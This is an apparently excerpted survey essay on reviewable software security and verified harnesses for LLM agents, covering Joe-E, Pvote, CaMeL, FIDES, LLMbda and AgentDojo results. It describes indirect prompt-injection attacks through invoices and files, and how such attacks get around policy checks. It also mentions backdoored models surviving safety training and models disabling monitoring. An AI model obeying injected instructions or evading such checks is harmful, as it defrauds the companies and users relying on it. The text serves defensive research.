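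The largest test was Waterken, a server for web applications that do not trust each other, with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. After each event, Waterken must save either all the changes or none. If it saved the purse that received a payment but not the one it came from, the total amount of money would increase. Joe-E helps the part that saves changes find all of them by preventing applications from hiding changes in global variables. But code that used this part might also keep a reference to a saved object and alter it later, and reviewers would have had to read all such code to rule that out. To avoid this, the developers required the objects passed in and out to be unchangeable, which the verifier checks automatically.

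The developers also used the graph method to review Waterken, and say it let them focus on a small fraction of the code at a time. This is encouraging, but they were reviewing their own system and did not measure the time saved or count the bugs that reviewers missed. The 4,000 lines of ordinary Java still need full review because they could break any of Joe-E's guarantees.

The hardest part was deciding which of Java's library calls are safe. A reference to one file should grant access to that file alone, but Java's file objects have a method that returns the parent directory. A program could call it repeatedly until it reached the root directory, and from there access every file on the disk. Another call opens a named file inside a given directory, but if no directory is given, it accepts any location on the disk. People have to find such exceptions one by one. Reviewers of a web browser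 written in E found that E's list of safe calls included several unsafe ones. Mettler and colleagues think they may have made similar mistakes and call this a substantial weakness of their approach. They also expect most programmers to need training, and they did not design Joe-E for converting existing Java programs.

Mettler's dissertation, *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, defines the broader goal. A system is reviewably secure if an experienced programmer with the source code can, with reasonable effort, become confident that it meets its stated security goals. This standard is less strict than a machine-checked proof, and it depends on who the reviewer is. But developers can design for ease of review, and an auditor could reasonably demand it before starting work.

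### Proofs about calls to unknown code

Even a short trusted module is hard to review if it calls code that nobody has checked, because that code may call back partway through one of the module's operations. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) develops a logic for proving what such calls cannot do. Its example is a shop with an account. Anyone with a reference to the account can pay money in, but a withdrawal also requires the account's key. To sell an item, the shop calls the buyer's payment code and gives it a reference to the account. The shop then sends the item if the balance has risen by the price since before the call.

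The buyer's code could be anything, so the shop needs to know that the call cannot empty the account. The argument has three premises:

- The buyer has no way to reach the key before the call.
- The shop's module never gives a key to outside code.
- Nobody can withdraw money without the key.

If all three are true, the balance cannot fall during the call, whatever the buyer's code does. The conclusion holds for every possible R, as the definition of a local claim requires.

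The second and third premises concern the entire module, and one careless operation can make them false. Drossopoulou and colleagues compare versions of the module with identical withdrawal code. The good version prevents anyone from changing an account's key after it is first set, but the bad version lets anyone change it at any time, so a thief can make a new key, attach it to the account and withdraw the money. The withdrawal code looks safe when read alone, so reviewers have to check the whole module.

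The guarantee lasts only until the call returns. A permanent guarantee that no outside code can reach the key would be useless, because the account's owner is also outside code and needs the key to spend the money. The logic therefore lets a reviewer prove statements such as "if nobody involved in this call can reach the key, the balance will not fall before the call ends". Drossopoulou and colleagues proved that the logic is sound, meaning any guarantee it proves is true, and checked the proof of the shop example by machine. So far the logic applies to a small language in which only one thing happens at a time.

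The guarantee protects the shop's balance but not its stock. A buyer's payment code could order a second item at the same price before paying for the first, and then pay once. Both orders would start from the same balance, so both comparisons would show that the balance had risen by the right amount, and the shop would send two items for the price of one.

### Pvote

Voting machines are a good test of reviewable software because the public has to accept the result without trusting the manufacturer. Yee (2007), in *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features*, was most concerned about the machine's own developers, who can hide deliberate flaws that even careful auditors will struggle to find. Official testing in the United States had repeatedly missed major accidental flaws. Yee's program, Pvote, has 460 lines of Python, compared with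 over 31,000 lines of source code in one commercial machine, the Diebold AccuVote TS.

Pvote is so short because Yee moved most of the work out of it. In an ordinary voting machine, the software lays out the ballot, draws the buttons and determines which screen comes next. With Pvote, officials prepare all of this in advance and store it in a ballot file, which contains the finished images and sound recordings and specifies what each touch or key press does. Pvote shows the images, plays the recordings, follows the file's instructions and records the selections. *Prerendered User Interfaces for Higher-Assurance Electronic Voting*, an earlier paper by Yee, Wagner and colleagues, proposed publishing this file before election day as an electronic sample ballot that anyone could try on an ordinary computer. The software that produces the file needs no review, because the public can inspect the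 file itself.

For Yee's claim about Pvote to hold, the program must not crash during a voting session, and it must let each voter cast only one ballot, only when the voter asks to. Its behaviour must depend only on the ballot file and the voter's actions, so it cannot treat a voter differently because of what earlier voters did, or behave well in tests and badly in the election. Reviewers can establish some of the required properties from the 460 lines of code alone, but others, such as showing the correct instructions and candidates' names, also depend on the ballot file.

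Many of Yee's design decisions made the program slower or the file larger to make review easier. The images are uncompressed, for example, because reviewers would otherwise have to check the code that decompresses them. The ballot file can describe many kinds of screen, so officials can improve the ballot's design without changing Pvote and having it reviewed again.

Yee also tried to reduce the work of checking the ballot file. A machine with audio might announce both "Candidate X has been selected" and "your current selection is Candidate X". If each message were recorded separately for each candidate, 20 candidates and 5 kinds of message would leave a reviewer with 100 recordings to check for the right name. Pvote can instead combine one recording of each name with one of each message, so the reviewer has only 25 to hear, and a program can check that the file uses them consistently. A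 person still has to judge whether a screen or recording is misleading. This is feasible because the recordings are fixed before the election, whereas the model writes the invoice agent's evening note anew each day.

The line counts exaggerate the difference between Pvote and the Diebold machine. Python programs tend to be shorter than equivalent programs in C++, the main language of the Diebold code, and Pvote relies on the Python interpreter and the operating system. Yee also intended Pvote to be only the part of a voting machine that interacts with the voter. But Pvote is small despite including difficult features. An earlier prototype worked only with a touchscreen, and Yee wrote Pvote to find out how much code it would take to serve blind voters and people who cannot use a touchscreen.

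### Checking the votes instead of the software

Yee also proposed publishing the anonymous votes that each machine records. Anyone could then add them up, so nobody would have to trust the software that counts the votes. Reviewers would still need to examine the machine, because if it recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, every count would include that error.

Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a stronger property software independence. In a software-independent system, an undetected error in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. One way to achieve this is to have the machine print each vote on paper for the voter to check. Officials keep the papers and later compare a random sample with the electronic records. If 2 per cent of the records are wrong, a sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one wrong record (1 − 0.98^200). If changing one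 vote in a thousand could alter the result, the same confidence requires a sample of about 4,000. The sample size depends on the error rate that officials need to detect, so a machine with a million lines of code needs no larger a sample than one with 460.

This kind of check is local in a different way from a review of Pvote, because nobody reads code. It works only if voters look at their papers and officials store them safely. It also finds errors only after people have voted, and a machine crash on election day can still keep people from voting. Pvote's short code helps prevent such failures, and Yee designed Pvote to work in machines with or without a paper record.

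Comparing records works for elections because the right answer is what the voter chose, and the voter can confirm it. Auditors have no such record for checking whether the invoice agent gave its real reason for a payment.

### Permitted access, badly used

Capabilities limit what a component can access, but they do not ensure that it uses that access well. Drossopoulou and colleagues write that object capabilities make secure programs possible without guaranteeing that any particular program is secure. Mettler and colleagues give the example of an image decoder downloaded from an untrusted source. In Joe-E, the program using the decoder can prevent it from sending data over the network, changing files or remembering one image while decoding the next, but a malicious decoder can still return the wrong picture.

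The PDF library in the harness has the same kind of power. It cannot reach the bank, but it can report an approved supplier's invoice for €4,200 as one for €42,000, and the gate will send the money. The developer could give the gate a monthly limit for each supplier, which would reduce the loss but not prevent it. Designers who apply capability rules to language models face the same problem, because a component that reads invoices has to be able to influence how much the company pays.

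## The case for putting safety claims in the software around the model

To an auditor, a language model is unknown code that influences what the company pays. Advocates of basing safety claims on the harness, the software around the model, therefore assume that the model may request any action the harness accepts at any moment. If the harness still prevents every forbidden effect, the safety claim holds for the current model and every later one.

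Moon and Varshney compare this to nuclear control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, and to relief valves, which open at a set pressure whatever caused it. They argue that methods that work on the model itself always rely on unprovable assumptions about its learned behaviour. For example, researchers have trained models whose hidden bad behaviour survived safety training, and models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reached an answer. These assumptions get harder to check as models become more able, but a proof about the harness still holds. Moon and Varshney also point out that many of the most feared outcomes have to cross a software boundary, because a model can't copy its own weights out of the company, empty an account, delete a database or switch off its monitoring without acting through some piece of software.

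### A proof that covers every model

The model can return any action, so we still need to describe the harness and specify what it must do. Moon and Varshney describe the harness as a state machine. In state *s*, the model issues an action *a*. The harness produces an event *e*, which is either an effect on the outside world or a record that nothing happened, and moves to a new state *s*′. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) defines which steps are allowed.

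There are two such machines. The abstract machine, M, is a short description of what the harness is supposed to do. The implementation machine, I, follows the harness's actual code, with all its detail. Moon and Varshney say that I refines M if it meets three conditions:

- **R1, matching starts:** the two machines begin in states that correspond to each other.
- **R2, matching steps:** whenever I takes a step from a state that corresponds to a state of M, M can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, and the two end in corresponding states again.
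- **R3, safety carries over:** if M's step obeys its policy Π_M, then I's matching step obeys its own policy Π_I.

The theorem then states that if every run of M obeys Π_M, whatever actions the model issues, and I refines M, then every run of I obeys Π_I, whichever model issues the actions. In symbols, for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every run of I that results from it,

Π_I(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds for every *i* ≥ 0.

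The proof starts with any run of I. R1 gives a matching starting state in M, and R2 gives a matching step in M for each step of I, using the same actions. Together these form a complete run of M, which satisfies Π_M by assumption. Applying R3 at each step shows that the run of I also satisfies the policy. The model's randomness does not affect the result, because the theorem covers every sequence of actions the model could produce.

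### The payee claim as a theorem

For the invoice agent, the model might have four actions: ReadMail, Pay(*x*, *m*) to request a payment of *m* euros to account *x*, WriteNote(text) and Wait. The event that matters is Sent(*x*, *m*), which means that money has left. Let *L* be the approved list, which none of the four actions can change. The policy is then one line:

if *e* = Sent(*x*, *m*), then *x* is in *L*.

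Only one rule in the abstract machine sends money. On Pay(*x*, *m*), it produces Sent(*x*, *m*) if *x* is in *L* and nothing otherwise, so every run obeys the policy.

The real gate also loads the list from a file, accepts account numbers with or without spaces, and calls the bank. The proof has to define when a real state corresponds to an abstract one, for instance when the two lists are the same after removing the spaces. Suppose a programmer speeds up the lookup by comparing only the last six digits. If the model requests a payment to an unlisted account that shares those digits with a listed one, the real gate sends the money and the abstract machine does nothing. R2 fails, and the proof checker rejects the gate. A test with 10,000 emails would probably miss this bug, since few would contain such an account.

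The policy can also refer to the state, so the same method can handle a monthly limit for each supplier. The gate keeps a running total *T*(*x*) for each supplier *x* and allows Sent(*x*, *m*) only if *T*(*x*) + *m* is at most the limit for *x*. The proof then also needs the invariant that *T*(*x*) always equals the sum of this month's payments to *x*.

But a true theorem about the limit can still mislead. Suppose the limit is €10,000, the company has already paid €8,000, and two copies of the gate are running at once. Each reads the €8,000 total, finds room for a €1,500 payment and sends it, bringing the total to €11,000. Moon and Varshney's state machine leaves out concurrency, so a proof in their style would not cover this case. The auditor has to check separately whether only one gate can run at a time.

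### The test on PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a roughly 100-line framework for building agents. A developer defines the agent's work as a graph of steps, and PocketFlow chooses the next step based on the action the current step returns. The verified interface has four types of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps.

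The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language that has a built-in verifier and can translate verified programs into Python. Language models produced the specifications and proofs for two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that models process), and Dafny checked the proof for each path through a workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

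An auditor who accepts the result still relies on:

- the policy, and the definitions of which real states and events correspond to which abstract ones,
- the code that turns the model's text into a typed action,
- Dafny's verifier and its translator to Python,
- the assumption that the agent has no other way to affect the world.

The method is attractive because this list does not include the model, its prompts or its training. The list is also short enough for an auditor to work through. It is less clear how well the method would scale. PocketFlow is about as small as a framework can be, and Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks, with dozens of action types, as the next test.

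The empty rule that passed every check came from the document workflow. The specification template had fields for the files read and the tools called, but this workflow read no files and called no tools. Its sensitive action was opening a document, and it could open only documents on its own list.

Normally the system hides the harness's code from the model that writes the safety property, so that the model can't just describe what the code already does. Without seeing the code, the model recorded each opened document as if it were a tool call. The names were wrong, but the rule still correctly required every opened document to be on the approved list. In a comparison run, Moon and Varshney let the model see the code. The model found that the template had no field for documents and left the record of tool calls empty, so the rule had nothing to check.

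Their automatic filters had deliberately damaged parts of the proof and confirmed that verification then failed. Both versions passed these filters because the filters damaged only the central part of the proof, and the empty rule was in a consequence drawn from it. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one state the system can reach. An auditor could ask for much the same thing by having the developer show a run in which the rule blocks an action.

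### What a shell does to the guarantee

Many useful agents, especially those that write software, have a shell action that runs any command the operating system accepts. If the invoice agent had Run(command) as a fifth action, the policy could restrict the command's text, but its effect would depend on everything installed on the machine. A script with a harmless name could read the bank credential and pay anyone. Moon and Varshney accept that with a general shell, the guarantee is only as good as whatever confines the shell. The auditor is then checking a sandbox of the kind that the seL4 and xv6 proofs support.

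Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, keeps such actions but treats shell commands, software patches and database queries as effects that need their own authorisation. For instance, the agent may learn from an error log which file failed, but the log's contents may not determine which command runs or mark a change as approved. Just before an action runs, a gate checks that someone with the authority has approved each sensitive field, the exact effect of the payload and the decision to act. In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks (58 per cent). The auditor has to trust the code that decides which effects are acceptable, and each kind of payload needs separate code.

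Other researchers replace the shell with a programming language that separates computing from acting. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs, and a type checker checks each one before it runs and rejects any that break the policy. The agent may do any computation that has no side effects, and it may start further agents under the same or a stricter policy.

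TACIT, the system that Odersky and colleagues describe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), does this with Scala, a language whose compiler can track which capabilities a piece of code holds. As Joe-E did with Java, TACIT forbids features that would let code get around the rules, such as reflection, and it prevents exceptions from carrying capabilities. It keeps secret data in a special container. *LACUNA* (2026) explains that a program can transform the contents only with a function that holds no capabilities, and the result stays in the container. An agent could therefore add up a secret payroll and pass on the total in its container, but it could not print a salary or send it anywhere. *LACUNA* extends the approach to a model that writes harmful code on purpose.

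These languages weaken the shell objection considerably, because an agent can write and run new programs while its effects stay narrow. They help less when the agent has to install and run other people's software, which isn't written in the safe language. They also add a large compiler to the trusted base. The Scala feature that tracks capabilities is still experimental.

### Keeping email from choosing the steps

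The payee gate restricts where money can go, but a fraudster's email may still influence everything the gate allows. Hidden text in an invoice might tell the model to pay an approved supplier early, or to forward the mailbox to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in data the agent reads, and the model follows them. One response is to record where each piece of data came from and use that record to limit what the data can influence.

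Most of this work assumes a weaker threat than Moon and Varshney do. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) spells out, the work assumes that the user, the tools and the planning model can be trusted and that the attacker controls only the data. Such a guarantee protects the company from fraudsters but not from a planning model that pursues its own aims.

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and has four parts:

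1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text when the program asks it to. It returns a value and cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of how each value was computed.
4. Labels on the values record where they came from and who may read them. Before each sensitive tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

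CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but holding one does not grant access to anything, as a token in seL4 would.

Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay everything due by Friday. The planning model might write a program that fetches the new emails, has the quarantined model extract the supplier, amount and due date from each, looks up the supplier's account in the company's records, and pays if the date is Friday or earlier. An instruction in an email such as "forward this mailbox to the address below" can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the email was opened. The quarantined model may still extract a false amount. The label on that amount shows that it came from an email, so a policy could require a person to approve such payments above, say, €5,000.

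One drawback of writing the program first is that the planning model has to know what a tool's output will look like before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that its agents needed full descriptions of each tool's output format to do reasonably well, and that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked them. The paper describes writing these as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. Tasks whose steps depend on what the data contains are a harder problem.

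### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft to handle more of those tasks. Like most agents, FIDES calls one tool at a time and then decides what to do next. Every message and tool result carries two labels, one for whether the data came from a trusted source and one for who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Anything derived from an untrusted source is also untrusted.

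FIDES enforces two basic policies. The agent can take an action with serious consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the choice of that action. It can send data only to people who are allowed to read all of it.

With these rules alone, an agent could do very little after opening its first email, because everything it decided from then on would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the planning model. The model receives only a name such as "email 1, body", which it can pass to another tool without reading the email. The policy can also set separate rules for each part of an action. For a payment, it could require the account to come from a trusted source but let the amount come from an invoice.

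When the next step depends on an email, the planning model can send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. An attacker can still control the answer, so the developer has to decide which actions can safely depend on it.

FIDES prevents the agent from sending secret data directly, but it does not provide noninterference, because an observer might still learn something secret from which actions the agent takes. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company's balance is low, the supplier learns that the balance is low even if the email contains no figures. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would more or less forbid an agent from acting publicly once it had read anything secret.

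### LLMbda

The labels in CaMeL and FIDES are only useful if the software never loses track of an influence. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. Some were in its rules for passing labels along, and others were where tracked code meets the ordinary code around it. The only full definition of CaMeL's rules is its Python implementation, which makes such gaps hard for an auditor to see. CaMeL's designers had called a formal treatment a crucial next step.

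Garby and colleagues therefore designed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents, and proved a theorem about every program in it. Labels mark values as untrusted, secret, both or neither, and a result takes on the labels of everything that went into it. If a secret determines whether some code runs, whatever that code produces is secret too. A conversation with a model also has a label, so once it includes an untrusted email, every later reply counts as untrusted. To prevent this, a program can make a temporary copy of the conversation, clear the copy, ask about the email there, and return to the original. The answer is still untrusted, but the original conversation keeps its label. A programmer can build a quarantined model this way from a few ordinary instructions, whereas CaMeL and FIDES build it into their architecture.

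The theorem is a form of noninterference. In its strict form, noninterference means that if two starting points differ only in secret values, such as a bank balance, an observer who can see only public values will see each possible outcome with the same probability in both cases. The theorem is about probabilities because a model's replies are partly random. The strict form is too strong here because the interpreter halts a program that is about to break a rule, and whether it halts can depend on the secret.

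So let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome *q* from the two starting points. Each may add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the chance that the program never finishes. The theorem says that there is a single ω such that

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, and the sum of all ω(*q*) is at most 1.

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to one, so both must equal ω and the observer learns nothing. If it fails to finish 2 per cent of the time from one start and 4 per cent from the other, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most the average of those two rates, 3 per cent.

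To find ω, Garby and colleagues define an imaginary interpreter that replaces any computation with an empty value as soon as it depends on something hidden from the observer. This interpreter never uses the secret, so it gives the same ω from both starts. It also reaches each outcome at least as often as the real interpreter, because it skips computations that might have failed.

The theorem covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and it holds however the interpreter parses the model's replies. Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved in Lean that its behaviour matches the definition in the theorem. The proofs treat the call to the model as an arbitrary function from conversations to replies, much like Moon and Varshney's procedure without a body. The auditor can therefore read the rules of the language and the policies in the tools, and doesn't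 have to look for gaps in the interpreter's tracking.

Real tasks sometimes require an agent to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has an instruction called *endorse* that relabels the data as trusted. For example, an agent might have a quarantined model sort emails into eight categories, then endorse the category and use it as the subject of a reply. An attacker could choose among the eight subjects, which is three bits of influence, but could not write a new one. Garby and colleagues proved that no use of *endorse* can leak a secret, but it can let an attacker's data trigger an action. How far the guarantee extends therefore depends on who writes the endorsements.

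### AgentDojo results

Most of these systems have published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues that simulates an office, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. A user gives the agent ordinary tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data it reads.

Costa and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no policy checks, and none succeeded with checks, after they set aside cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. But the checks reduced the basic agent's success rate on banking tasks from 99 per cent to 38 per cent. FIDES, with its hidden variables and quarantined model, reached 53 per cent under the same checks. On travel tasks, the success rate of FIDES with checks rose from 41 per cent with GPT-4o to 68 per cent with o1, a better model that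 reasons at length before it answers.

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on 16 banking tasks. They ran each task three times without attacks and also paired each task with nine attacks.

| Agent and model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
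| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | on | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | on | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Attacks succeeded against Randori in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeL blocked every attack when its checks were on, but completed only 38 per cent of the tasks, compared with about 70 per cent when they were off. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so its totals are smaller. The margins of error are wide, around 20 percentage points or more either way, because there were only 16 different tasks. The drop in CaMeL's task completion is large and appeared with both models, but Randori's small lead over CaMeL without checks could easily be chance.

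The attack figures make all these systems look stronger than they are. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the agent's program would never call. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program contains no payment, and text hidden in the data cannot add one. Writing the program before reading the data is usually enough to defeat such an attack. The policy checks matter for the other 47 pairs.

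Both successful attacks on Randori came from one of those 47. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. The labels were correct, and the agent did what the user asked. An approved list like the invoice agent's would have stopped a payment to an unknown account, but this user had in effect told the agent to pay whoever the file named.

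Randori's program could act on the file only because it endorsed the contents. When Garby and colleagues removed *endorse*, the attack failed, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The planning model writes endorsements before it sees any outside data, so an attacker can't ask for one, but Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a careless planning model from endorsing freely. For programs without endorsements, they can make the local claim that even a fully compromised model has no more power than the tools' own checks allow. If the model may endorse data as it likes, the claim that untrusted data cannot trigger a payment depends on the model's judgement again. An auditor who wants the stronger claim could require that only the developer write endorsements, and then read each one.

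### Is the cost falling?

Better design has clearly reduced the drawbacks of narrow interfaces. Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL comes from how it corrects errors in its programs. A program written in advance often fails on the first attempt, and error messages can contain untrusted data, so a planning model that reads them to fix the program can be attacked. Randori first tests and corrects the program in a simulated environment where all the data is harmless, and runs it in the real one only once it works.

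Other results from 2026 are mixed. When Zhou and colleagues turned on their policies for AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their agent completed 8 of 21 tasks, down from 15. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging figure in *PACE*, where they tested a system that checks each tool call just before it runs. On eight benchmarks, their agent lost at most three percentage points of usefulness compared with an undefended one. It had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. But the version they tested can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, or repair a call and send it without checking it again. The paper's proofs apply to a stricter version that Li and colleagues did not test, so their results don't show how much usefulness an agent would lose with the proven guarantees.

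Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, try to lose less by making the rules more exact. In their system, each field of an action has one permitted source. If a user asks the agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report on them in a named code repository, the PDFs may supply the tables but not the repository name. The model only proposes actions, and a short deterministic checker decides whether to allow them. When they replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, the checker accepted nothing unsafe and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on harmless actions. The exactness matters, because when they merged all the sources into one trusted category, the checker wrongly accepted 94 per cent of the events it should have refused. However, replaying recorded events is easier than facing an attacker who adapts, which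 they leave for later testing.

Some of the remaining task failures aren't really the fault of the designs. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and do what it said, which a defence against hidden instructions has to prevent. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. Zhou and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such actions, but people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. A company can often do better by supplying information that the benchmark lacks, such as a list of the suppliers it pays. With that list, the invoice agent can act on an untrusted invoice without using the invoice to determine which account to pay.

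How much usefulness an agent loses to the harness therefore depends on the job. For paying invoices, booking rooms or filing reports, a developer can list the few effects the agent needs, and the 2026 systems suggest that a well-designed harness would take away little. A developer can't write such a short list for an assistant that has to handle any request, and the loss there is still large.

### Effects that go around the boundary

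All these guarantees depend on effect exclusivity, and a bug in the operating system can break it. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could give an ordinary program full control of the machine. It went undetected for nearly a decade until it was disclosed in April 2026. Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified harness inside a sandbox, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

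A running system can also differ from its formal model in more ordinary ways. In LLMbda's banking tests, the bank was itself a program written in LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet modeled real external tools. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to prove that untrusted data cannot corrupt an agent's long-term memory, likewise notes that the checked proofs do not establish that a deployed harness matches the formal model. To check that match, an auditor has to compare the proof's list of actions with every credential, network connection and writable file that the agent's process can reach, which is routine work for a security engineer.

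The route through people is harder to close. Santos-Grueiro points out that text which does nothing when the agent writes it can still influence a person or another program that reads it later. The risk from another program is manageable if that program treats the text as untrusted again. For a person, suppose a fraudster's email causes the model to write in its evening note that a regular supplier has changed banks and that somebody should update the approved list. The finance manager adds the new account, and the next morning the gate pays it. The theorem still holds, because every payment went to an account on the list. To protect the list, the company needs a rule for changing it, such as phoning the supplier on a number it already had, and the auditor has to check that the staff follow the rule.

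## The case that claims about the model itself can become local

No rule in the harness stops the model from misleading the finance manager in its evening note. To find out whether it is likely to do so, someone has to study the model. Some researchers therefore try to prove properties of the network, or to find the few parts of it that determine whether a claim is true. An auditor could then treat those parts as K.

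### Why a trained network has no obvious small part

For each token of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Neurons do much of this computation. A neuron multiplies the numbers it reads by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is how strongly the neuron fires, and it scales a fixed pattern of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

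A reviewer can check one class of a Joe-E program alone because the language prevents other code from accessing its private fields. In a neural network, by contrast, every layer can read whatever the earlier layers wrote, so no interface separates the part that adds up invoices from the part that chooses a polite phrase. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the output and does little to keep the network's functions separate, so a single computation uses many weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can also take part in many computations and contribute differently to each.

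A part of a model that is labelled with one job may also have others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that helps the model name John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also helps it name John as the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire didn't mention John, so a reviewer relying on that description would have misunderstood both jobs.

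### Proofs about every nearby input

One way around this is to prove something about the network's outputs without understanding its parts. The most common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Let *f*(*x*, *j*) be the score that an image classifier gives to label *j* for image *x*, and let *c* be the correct label. The classifier is robust at *x* within a distance ε if

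*for every image x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε, f(x′, c) > f(x′, j) for every other label j.*

A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. If each value may move by up to two steps in either direction, the formula covers about 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, so verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's output and carries those limits forward through the layers.

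In a small example network, the input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and there are two neurons, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*). The output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method records a range for each neuron. Both ranges are 0 to 1, which only shows that *y* is at most 2, so the proof fails even though the claim is true. The ranges don't record that the two neurons can't both be positive at once.

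A better method gives each neuron's output an upper limit that is a straight-line function of *x*. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two limits, *x* cancels, so *y* is at most 1, which proves the claim.

In larger networks, even the straight lines are often too loose. The verifier then splits the problem, for instance into the cases *x* ≤ 0 and *x* ≥ 0. In each case one of the two neurons is off, so the limits become exact. This method is called branch and bound, and it can be very slow because each split may double the number of cases. Fifty neurons that could each be on or off allow up to 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion.

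Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far these methods had come by July 2026. The winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The track included 400 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled at least 191 of these, since it failed on only 209 questions in the whole track.

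The competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the questions were about it. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept these classifiers shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 32 billion parameters is about 400,000 times larger than these classifiers.

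Size isn't the only limit, because developers usually have to train a network for provability. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained classifiers with a method designed to make robustness easier to prove, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
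| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

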